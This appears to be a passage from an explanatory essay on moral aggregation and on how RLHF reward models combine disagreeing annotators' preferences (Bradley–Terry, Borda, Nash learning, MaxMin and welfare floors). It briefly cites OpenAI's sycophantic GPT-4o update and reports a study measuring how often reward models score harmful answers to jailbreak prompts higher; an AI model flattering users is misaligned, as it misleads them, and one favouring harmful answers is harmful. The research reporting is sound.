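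Patrick Tomlin raised a further problem in 2017. The sixty fingers win against the ten legs, and adding one person in danger of death to each side seems like it should change nothing, since the new claims are equal. But each side now faces a claim of 100, so the fingers stop counting but the legs don't, and the legs win by 350 to 100. In 2020 Aart van Gils and Tomlin examined a repair called *local relevance*, on which fingers can count against the opposing legs even when they can't count against the opposing life. The two lives then cancel out, and the fingers win as before. Local relevance doesn't remove the cycle, because each of the cycle's three comparisons has only one size of claim on each side.

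In a 1997 article, Alastair Norcross defended full aggregation by arguing that some number of headaches is worse than one death. He reasoned that one death is less bad than a large number of slightly smaller harms, those are less bad than a much larger number of harms slightly smaller again, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from step to step, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either hold that at some step no increase in numbers makes up for a slight decrease in severity, or deny that "worse than" carries over. Limited aggregation denies that it carries over, which is why it produces cycles.

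He also pointed to speed limits. A lower limit on motorways would save lives and only inconvenience everyone else, yet few people think governments are obliged to impose it. Critics reply that drivers share the risk. Each may prefer a faster journey with a tiny chance of death, so nobody is giving up a known person's life for other people's convenience.

But on this reply, the answer depends heavily on whether we look at risks or at results. Suppose a pill cures a headache at a one-in-a-million risk of death, and ten million people want it. About ten will die. We should hand out the pills if we judge by each person's prospects, but if we judge by what will happen, we are accepting ten deaths to cure headaches. Joe Horton argued in 2020 that views of this kind have unacceptable implications in cases with risk and several decisions, and defenders have to choose which of the two judgements to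 abandon.

Parfit's strongest case against discounting small benefits involves no risk. It targets the principle that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others another minute each. Suppose a community of just over a million people follows this principle once for each member, so everyone gains a year. If they had given everyone else the minute each time, each person would have gained about a million minutes, or about two years. Chappell and Meissner add that a choice is worth the same whether or not we repeat it, so if giving the minutes is better over a million such choices, it is also better in a single one.

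Someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously should reject that last step. In the repeated case, the minutes each person gains make up for the year she gave up, so nobody has a complaint. In the single case, one person loses a year and others gain a minute each. The arithmetic is the same, but it settles the single case only for people who already think it doesn't matter who receives the benefits.

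Defenders of aggregation can still explain away part of the intuition about Jones. People respond in much the same way to a million viewers and a billion because nobody can properly imagine either number, which weakens any confident claim about "however many" viewers. This difficulty also weakens our confidence in the total, since we can't picture the benefit to a billion viewers well enough to see that it outweighs Jones's hour of pain.

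### One case, several rules

These disputes affect even a simple choice between giving everyone in a group 2 units of welfare and giving half of them 3 and the other half 1. The total is the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A prioritarian prefers the equal distribution, as does someone who multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it. In the table, each row shows the welfare of one person from each half of the group, and the square root represents one possible degree of priority to the worse off.

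| Welfare | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2.73 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 3.00 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 3.24 | 5 | 1 |

The rules differ in how much the better-off half must gain before they rank an unequal outcome above an equal one. The sum and the sum of square roots both rank 4 and 1 above 2 and 2. The product ranks the two outcomes equally, so the better-off half must get more than 4 for the unequal outcome to rank higher. Maximin ranks 2 and 2 higher even if the better-off half gets a million while the other half gets 1.

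The product is a form of priority, since ranking by the product of positive numbers is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms. On this rule, doubling one person's welfare exactly offsets halving another's. The rule also does not need a common unit for comparing people's welfare. If we measure Tess's welfare in units ten times as small, every product becomes ten times as large and the ranking stays the same. But the rule does need a meaningful zero for each person, and it gives strange results at or below zero. If one person is at 0, the product is 0 however well everyone else is doing, and two negative welfare levels multiply to a positive number.

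If a group accepts Harsanyi's conditions and ranks outcomes by the product, it must also hold that when Ruth chooses only for herself, she should be indifferent between a certain 2 units and an even chance of 4 or 1. The gamble is worth 2.5 units on average, which is more than the certain 2.

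## How a reward model combines the judgements of many people

Combining preferences requires a voting rule if people vote, or a unit for measuring welfare if their welfare is added up. Developers who train a reward model often choose neither openly, and the statistical formula they fit to annotators' picks determines whose preferences prevail when annotators disagree.

### From comparisons to scores

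The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores r that a reward model gives to two answers into the chance that an annotator picks A over B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the chances unchanged.

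Developers then look for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which is the same as minimising a loss, the sum of −log σ(r(picked) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Suppose Ruth and Sam pick A and Tess picks B. If d is A's score minus B's, the probability of these three picks is σ(d) × σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)), which is largest when σ(d) is two-thirds. The fitted value of d is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69.

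Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, and it underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that in that setting a player's ability is fixed and the result of each game depends partly on chance. Paul Christiano and colleagues brought the formula into RLHF in 2017 as a special case of a rule from the study of human choice.

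With annotators, the randomness may come from who happens to get the question. Ruth, Sam and Tess are each certain of their answer, but because two of them pick A, they produce the same data as one hesitant person who picks A two times out of three. The formula gives A a lead of 0.69 in both cases. This describes the hesitant person well, because she scores A a little higher than B, but it doesn't match the opinion of any of the three voters.

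### From scores to behaviour

The developers next train the language model to maximise

average score − (1/β) × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score). Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × A's lead in score).

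This can turn a small disagreement into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A, which makes its reward only 0.2 higher than B's, and the original model produced A and B equally often.

| β | How often the trained model chooses A over B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At β = 1 the model's answers match the annotators' split, but at β = 20 the model almost never gives B, even though 45% of annotators prefer it. Halpern and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, in which training concentrates on a few high-scoring answers and amplifies the majority's view.

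The trained model's choices also depend on the original model's tendencies. If the original model produced B nine times as often as A, the trained model would choose A only 45% of the time even at β = 10. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that a developer who relies on a low β to avoid extremes is steering towards a midpoint between the annotators' preferences and those tendencies, which nobody chose to represent what people want.

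### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

With two answers, the one that most annotators pick gets the higher score. With three or more, each answer's score must fit several comparisons at once, so the result can differ from a majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda rule, which counts how often voters rank each option above another. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each answer's score can be set independently.

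1. For two answers y and z, let p be the share of annotators who prefer y, and let d be y's lead. The pair adds −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)) to the loss.
2. If we raise y's score slightly, this amount changes at the rate σ(d) − p, which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
3. At the best fit, no small change in y's score reduces the loss. The differences between predicted and actual shares must therefore add up to zero across all of y's opponents, so y's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
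4. Now take an answer with any score t and work out its predicted average win rate against the whole list, counting half a win against itself. This rate rises with t. So an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.
5. An answer's average win rate is its Borda total divided by a number that is the same for every answer. The scores therefore put the answers in Borda order.

In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, red had 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five preferred blue to red. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these preferences predict that 58% of people would pick red over blue, when 40% do, and that 82% would pick red over green, when everyone does. The two errors cancel, so red's average across the two comparisons is right.

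Halpern and colleagues trace the result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and several later writers found the equality in step 3 but assumed that the formula had generated the data. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the connection with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

Real reward models don't meet the proof's assumptions. They are trained on a small sample of comparisons, and one network scores every answer, so changing one score also changes others. The theorem therefore describes the goal of the fitting but doesn't guarantee how a particular model will behave. Where the theorem holds, answers score highly if they do reasonably well against most alternatives. Admirers of the Borda rule see these answers as good compromises, while critics think the rule favours bland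 ones.

### Taking majority votes first

A small change in how developers prepare the data can change the voting rule. If several annotators judge the same pair, the developers may record only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Every pair then has a win rate of 1 or 0, so an answer's average win rate depends only on how many opponents it beats. Ranking answers this way is called *Copeland's rule*.

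Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it now comes first. Because blue never loses in the simplified data, the gaps between the scores would grow without limit, but developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof allows for such a penalty.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have taken majority votes first, citing work from 2020 to 2024. In the colour example, this step decides whether red or blue wins, though a developer may see it as cleaning the data.

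### When the same choices hide different stakes

To illustrate what can go wrong, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, American federal aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer answers without this information, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users then have a little less to read, but poorer users may miss advice they need to afford college.

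Suppose 80% of users prefer the answer without the aid information. Its fitted lead is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose each of the 80% gains 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot leaves the information out, and consider two possible losses for each of the other 20%:

| Loss to each of the 20% | Average effect of leaving the information out | Better answer on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 | With the information |
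| 1 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6 | Without it |

The users make the same choices in both cases, so the reward model learns the same scores. Collecting more comparisons would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method based only on such choices can always identify the answer with the higher average utility.

Even if people with more at stake choose more consistently, the combined win rate doesn't reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Users with 1 to gain from the shorter answer would prefer it 73% of the time, and users with 10 to lose would almost never prefer it. Across all users, the shorter answer would win 58% of comparisons. But it would also win 58% if every user gained about 0.34 from it, and in that case leaving out the information would be better on average. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025)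 proves that when choices are noisy in this way, the learned scores can be arbitrarily far from the average of people's own scores, even with two people and two answers.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's utilities vary randomly around the average, in the same pattern for every answer. These conditions may roughly hold when annotators compare two summaries of a news story. They do not hold for the grant, which matters enormously to some people and hardly at all to others.

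It might seem that the trouble arises only when a majority outvotes people with more at stake. In the next example, adapted from one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, the majority and the average agree. The table shows what three possible answers are worth to each group:

| Share of users | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
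| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Answer 1 beats each of the other two with 60% of users and has by far the highest average utility. But answer 2 wins 40% of its comparisons with answer 1 and 90% with answer 3, so its average win rate is 65%, while answer 1's is 60%. The reward model therefore scores answer 2 highest, although answer 1 would win under both a majority vote and a utilitarian sum.

If users could report how much utility they get, least-squares regression, a standard statistical method, would recover the average. The amounts would still need a common unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

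### When annotators answer different questions

Annotators may also disagree because they apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each kind of judgement and on both together. They collected pairs of answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

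The reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. Pooling the two kinds of judgement had roughly the effect of treating helpfulness as a partial excuse for helping someone commit a crime, which few people would want a chatbot to do.

The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat. In the original data, the type of request usually showed which standard applied, so the team removed this clue by having a language model relabel half of the comparisons by the other standard. The team also tried a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the figure to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgements by two percentage points. A developer still has to decide what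 to do when the range shows that people's judgements conflict.

### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's Borda score depends on which answers it is compared with, and in RLHF a language model usually generates those answers. Language models often write the same answer many times with small changes in wording, order or length.

Suppose we add a second shade of blue to the colour example, and everyone ranks it just below the original blue. Two people now rank the colours red, green, blue, second blue, and the other three rank them blue, second blue, red, green.

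| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 11 |
| Red | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 9 |
| Second blue | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 4 |

Blue now beats red 11 to 9, whereas before it lost 7 to 6. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. If we had added a second red instead, ranked just below the first, red would have won 12 to 9.

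Developers can merge exact copies before training, but it is harder to decide when two differently worded answers are the same. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose fitting the scores with less weight on answers that have close neighbours. Their method places all possible answers in a space where similar ones are close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies split a region of the space among themselves, so each gets less weight than an answer with no close neighbours. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights.

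Suppose there are four shades of blue that people can't tell apart, so they choose evenly between them. Without weights, blue beats red by 13.5 to 13. If each blue gets a quarter of the weight that red and green have, the four together count as much as one blue did, and red leads by one point again. The method removes the effect of the copies, but it doesn't make blue win, even though most people prefer blue.

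Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding an answer sufficiently similar to an existing one changes the weighted scores very little. In a test where language models supplied the answers and judgements, near-copies affected their method much less than the standard one. The proof assumes that people value nearby answers almost equally, so the guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance. A measure based on wording would treat "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" as near-copies, though they give opposite advice.

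### When annotators misreport

Annotators may also be able to gain by lying. Picking the answer you like less can't help you when there are only two, but with three or more, voters can exploit the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences. Annotators can do the same, because a reward model is trained on false picks in the same way as honest ones.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined how much damage dishonest feedback can do. In their model, each annotator cares about certain features of an answer and reports whatever preferences will bring the trained system closer to what she wants. They studied a method that estimates each person's reward and then maximises a cautious estimate of the average. In the worst case, one annotator who pretends to care strongly about a feature that neither she nor anyone else values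 can reduce average welfare almost to zero, even when honest reports would have allowed nearly the highest level possible.

A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can ever do better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result in voting theory that implies a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed answers. That annotator may want an answer worthless to everyone else, and the two fixed answers may be worthless to everybody. With ten annotators, a strategyproof method could therefore lose nine-tenths of the achievable welfare.

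One proposed compromise estimates how much weight each annotator gives each feature, then takes the median of those weights. Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one claims a weight of 100, the average jumps from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. An annotator can still gain slightly by lying because the estimates are uncertain. Under further assumptions, including that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others, the result approaches the best average as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

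This method requires a record of which annotator made each comparison, so developers who pool the data anonymously can't use it. They may not need it for ordinary paid work, because an annotator who sees a few unrelated requests has little idea how her picks will affect the final model. An organised group that rates a public chatbot would have a clearer aim and more influence. The proofs show what such a group could do in the worst case, but not how often annotators lie.

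### Human comparisons among other training signals

Human judgements are only one influence on current models. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that pooled user approval could still affect a leading product in 2025. But the company did not publish how much weight it gave each reward signal, and its explanation of one update does not show how much such feedback shapes the models of 2026.

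When a program can check the answer to a task, such as a calculation or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correct answers without asking annotators which they prefer, so there is no disagreement about taste to resolve. A program can't check the chatbot's advice on college admissions, because users disagree about what it should include.

Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge answers by the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with the annotators 63% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with them about as often, so by that measure GPT-3.5 was no worse a substitute than a researcher. But it still differed from the annotators on more than a third of the comparisons, and using one model for every comparison would replace the annotators' varied opinions with that model's tendencies.

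In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI judge evaluates answers against a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that this moves the aggregation problem to the writing of the list, since someone has to combine people's views into it, perhaps with public input, and decide what to do when principles conflict.

The Borda result can apply here too, because its proof depends only on the comparisons, not on who makes them. Suppose an AI judge uses one randomly chosen principle for each comparison, and developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to its picks. Each principle then counts as a voter. If four principles slightly favour leaving out the aid information and a fifth strongly favours including it, the shorter answer again scores ln 4 higher.

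## What a learned reward loses, and which other rules do better

The Borda result depends on the assumption that a reward model can give every answer its own score. Under that assumption, if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the answers, so they can score answers that nobody has judged, but they can also give the higher score to an answer that every annotator ranked below the other.

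### A preference that everyone shares

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of an answer, its accuracy and its friendliness, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. Every annotator wants more of both. For 80% of them, a unit of friendliness is worth three units of accuracy, and for the other 20% it is the other way round. They compare two answers to each of two requests:

| Request | The accurate answer, compared with the friendly one | Annotators who prefer the accurate answer |
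|---|---|---|
| First | 2 units more accurate, 1 unit less friendly | 20% |
| Second | 1 unit more accurate, 2 units less friendly | 20% |

Annotators split the same way both times, so the Bradley–Terry model scores the accurate answer 1.39 below the other in each pair, since ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If accuracy has weight p and friendliness has weight q, then 2p − q = −1.39 and p − 2q = −1.39, which gives p = −0.46 and q = 0.46. The reward model therefore penalises accuracy, even though every annotator wants it. Given two equally friendly answers to a third request, it would score the less accurate one higher. Collecting everyone's picks on that request may not fix this. If one answer is 0.2 units more accurate and annotators judge this pair as often as each of the other two, the weight on accuracy rises only to −0.13.

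A linear reward scores an answer by giving each feature a weight and adding up the results. Every annotator gives positive weight to both accuracy and friendliness. But in both pairs in the data, one answer is more accurate and the other is friendlier, so the picks mostly show how people trade one feature for the other. The linear reward that fits these picks best gives accuracy a negative weight, although no annotator does.

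Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward learned with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide family of similar losses, can contradict a preference that all annotators share, as Halpern and colleagues report. The proof assumes that the learner has every annotator's preference on every pair, so missing data doesn't explain the failure. In the example, a linear reward that respects unanimity is easy to find, since any single annotator's weights provide one. The fitting method misses it because it minimises the total error, which can mean a small error on a unanimous pair if that improves the fit elsewhere.

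Sometimes no linear reward respects unanimity. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) place three answers at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward must rise or fall along the line, so it can't rank the middle answer first, even if that answer is everyone's favourite. They report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended this result to polynomial rewards of limited degree. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the learned reward does respect unanimity, but it can still contradict majorities.

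Nasipuri and colleagues then ask how much linear scores must be adjusted to meet both requirements. They allow a bonus to be added to each answer's linear score. If three answers score 0, 1 and 2, a bonus of 1.001 puts the answer that scored 1 first. They look for the smallest total bonus that makes the scores agree with every unanimous preference and with the majority preferences, except some that must be dropped when majorities form a cycle. In the worst case, this total grows with the square of the number of answers. With 100 answers, it can be at least 1,250 times the lead that the method requires each preferred answer to have.

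A bonus for one answer doesn't apply to a new answer, so developers can deploy only the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also propose a method that chooses the linear weights to reduce violations directly. On a dataset of human deliberation that records each annotator's labels, it produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry reward, leaving about five-sixths of them.

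### How much average utility a method can lose

A method can respect every unanimous preference and still serve people badly when they disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly with *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average, and in the worst case only half.

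They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that people sometimes pick the answer they value less. Someone picks x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's utility. Here β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer, whereas in the formula for training a language model it set how strongly training favours high scores. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

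(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Reliable annotators make the problem worse because annotators' mistakes contain information about how much they care. In the original vote, Tess gains 5 from B while Ruth and Sam gain 1 each from A. On the new scale, these gains are 1 and 0.2. At β = 5, Ruth and Sam each pick A only 73% of the time, while Tess almost always picks B. A gets 49% of the picks, so B wins narrowly. At β = 10, Ruth and Sam each pick A 88% of the time, and A wins with 59%.

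Even at β = 5, the mistakes don't always show which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority has ten times as much at stake, as in the college admissions example. In any comparison of two answers, people pick each one almost exactly half the time, so the picks give almost no information about which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, so a method that can't find it loses a factor of 2.5.

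If nothing keeps the trained model near the original one, RLHF chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of the minimum distortion, or 6.42 at β = 5. For large β, its distortion can be about twice the minimum. The same limits apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' picks between chatbots.

RLHF can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original. The following example uses a construction by Gölz and colleagues, with β = 5:

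| Share of people | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Suppose almost every comparison in the data involves answer 3, perhaps because the developers collected comparisons with a better model's answers. Answer 1 beats answer 3 in 3.0% of comparisons and answer 2 beats it in 3.1%, so answer 2 gets a higher score than answer 1. Now suppose the original model almost never produces answer 3. The trained model can't move far from the original, so it can only shift between answers 1 and 2. It shifts to answer 2, although answer 1 is worth nearly eight times as much on average. At β = 10, a similar example with a minority of one person in 5,000 gives a loss by a factor of about 500, and the loss grows exponentially with β.

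This example works only if the comparison data differ sharply from what the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the data match the model's output. Their bounds are also theorems about a single request with unlimited data, and they don't show how much utility any actual chatbot loses.

### A lottery over a majority cycle

A single score per answer also can't represent a majority cycle. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, each answer would have to score ln 2 higher than the next, which is impossible because the score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

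*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features can make this problem worse. With few features, a reward model may represent two of the answers identically, so the cycle doesn't appear. More features distinguish the answers, but the model must then fit comparisons that no scores can match. On three real datasets, the model's total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

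Maximal lotteries avoid the problem by using the majorities directly. The 23 ballots that gave three voting rules three different winners contain a cycle:

- X beats Y by 12 to 11, a margin of 1.
- Y beats Z by 13 to 10, a margin of 3.
- Z beats X by 15 to 8, a margin of 7.

Whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another. The group can instead choose at random, using a lottery that no single option or other lottery can beat on average. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two, so X gets 3/11, Y gets 7/11 and Z gets 1/11.

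To check this, suppose someone proposes replacing the lottery with X. When the lottery picks Y, X wins by 1, and when it picks Z, X loses by 7. X's average margin is 7/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 7, which is 0. The same calculation gives 0 for Y and Z, so no replacement wins on average.

Y gets the highest probability because its only defeat is the narrowest one. Z, the Borda winner, gets 9%. If one option beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, as it would choose blue in the earlier colour example. If an exact copy of an option is added, the option and its copy together get the same probability the option had alone, although Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change the lottery.

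The drawback is that the result depends on luck. Two people who send the same request may get different answers, and one in eleven gets Z, which most voters like less than Y. When annotators are reliable, the lottery also doesn't account for how much each person stands to gain or lose. In the original vote, it always chooses A because A has two votes, and Tess's gain of 5 makes no difference.

### Training against an opponent

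Nobody can list every possible answer to a request and calculate a lottery over them. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, approaches the same result through training:

1. Developers train a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. It doesn't have to give either answer a score of its own, so it can represent a cycle.
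2. The language model and an opponent each answer the same request.
3. Training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the predictor expects to beat the opponent's.
4. The opponent is usually a version of the language model itself, so it improves too.

If the language model always answers Y, an opponent can win by answering X. The best reply to X is Z, and the best reply to Z is Y. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. With these three answers and no limit on drift, the equilibrium is the lottery of 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11.

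The method's distortion exactly matches the minimum that no method can avoid when each person makes one comparison:

| Limit on drift from the original model | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 6.42 at β = 5, and at least about β when β is large | 2.53 at β = 5, and about β/2 when β is large |
| Some | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound if developers choose pairs in certain ways | The same as without a limit |

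The earlier example with three answers shows why the limit doesn't hurt Nash learning. The model and its opponent both have to stay close to the original model, so both rarely give answer 3. The competition is mainly between answers 1 and 2, and answer 1 wins 71% of those comparisons. RLHF chose between them by how each did against answer 3, even though the limit makes that answer rare.

This works only if the predictor is accurate about answers 1 and 2, even though almost nobody compared the two. The theorem assumes enough data on every pair, and its guarantee weakens when some pairs are rare. The guarantee also covers only average utility, so a small group could still get nothing.

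### Protecting the group that does worst

Some developers want to protect minorities that a pooled reward model would outvote. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. This preserves the minority's influence but lowers the total reward. The moral argument for accepting a lower total is that the worst off should have priority.

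To find the lowest group, though, developers have to compare the groups' levels of reward, and comparisons of answers don't reveal levels. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change which answers they predict the group will pick. But it can change which answer is best for the lowest group, as the earlier comparison of maximin with the sum showed. It can also change which answer has the larger product of scores, though never which has the larger sum.

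*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose we combine the groups' rewards for an answer into one number and want the resulting ranking to be the same for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Under mild conditions, the combination must then be *affine*, a weighted sum plus a constant. The weighted sum here follows from what comparisons leave unknown about the rewards, whereas Harsanyi derived his from conditions on preferences over gambles.

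The theorem doesn't show that protecting the worst off is wrong. A developer can still do it by setting a zero point for each group, for example by measuring the group's gains relative to the original model's answers, but this choice can determine who counts as worst off. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights, and Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

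The sum's common unit comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which infers larger differences in reward from more consistent choices. If one group chooses less consistently than another but cares just as much, the sum gives that group too little weight.

### Putting a floor under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set the zero point by comparing a model with one that picks randomly between two answers. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the example of accuracy and friendliness. For each request, they take the first answer's features minus the second's and multiply the difference by how far the model's chance of picking the first is above one half. The model's *impact* is the average of this product over all requests.

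Suppose a model gives the accurate answer to the first request and the friendly answer to the second, and both requests are equally common. The first contributes ½ × (2, −1) and the second −½ × (1, −2), and their average is the impact, (0.25, 0.25). People therefore get slightly more accuracy and friendliness than they would from random picks. To find each person's gain, we multiply each part of the impact by that person's weight for it and add the results. For the majority, with weights of 1 and 3, the gain is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

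| How the model answers | Gain for the 80% | Gain for the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the friendly answer | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| The friendly answer 80% of the time | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.54 |
| Accurate to the first request, friendly to the second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled reward model's own probabilities produce the second row. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the requests in training match those in use, anonymous RLHF has the same average effect on welfare as picking a random annotator for each request and doing what that person chooses. In this example, the result harms the minority and has the lowest average. The last row has the highest average and is best for the minority, but developers can find it only if they know each group's weights.

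Once developers know these weights, they can require that nobody's gain falls below some floor and then maximise the average. A floor of 0 rules out the first two rows. The requirement in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Setting the floor at the highest level everyone can reach at once gives the max-min rule.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, both RLHF and maximizing the average left some people worse off than random picks would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting the preferences of a small number of people. The team calculated these gains and losses from weights fitted to people's choices. It didn't train a language model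 with floors or measure how any user fared.

### What more can be learned from each person

These methods need to know who made which comparison, or at least which comparisons came from the same kind of person. The reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which helped with jailbreak prompts, works with ordinary anonymous data. But Shirali and colleagues prove that, with only anonymous comparisons, most practical learning methods can't reliably recover how much people's reward differences vary. Developers can therefore treat a wide range as a sign that an answer may be contested, but they can't tell from it how strongly the two sides feel.

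Two comparisons per person reveal more than one. Suppose half of all picks favour A over B. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may strongly prefer A and the other half B. If we could ask everyone twice, 25% of people would pick A both times in the indifferent population, and 50% would in the divided one.

People remember what they said, so asking the same question twice may not work. Shirali and colleagues instead propose collecting two different comparisons from each person and training a model to predict the two answers jointly. The model can then estimate how people would answer if the same question were asked twice. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard training favoured a compromise, while a correction based on these estimates moved the system towards answers with a higher average reward.

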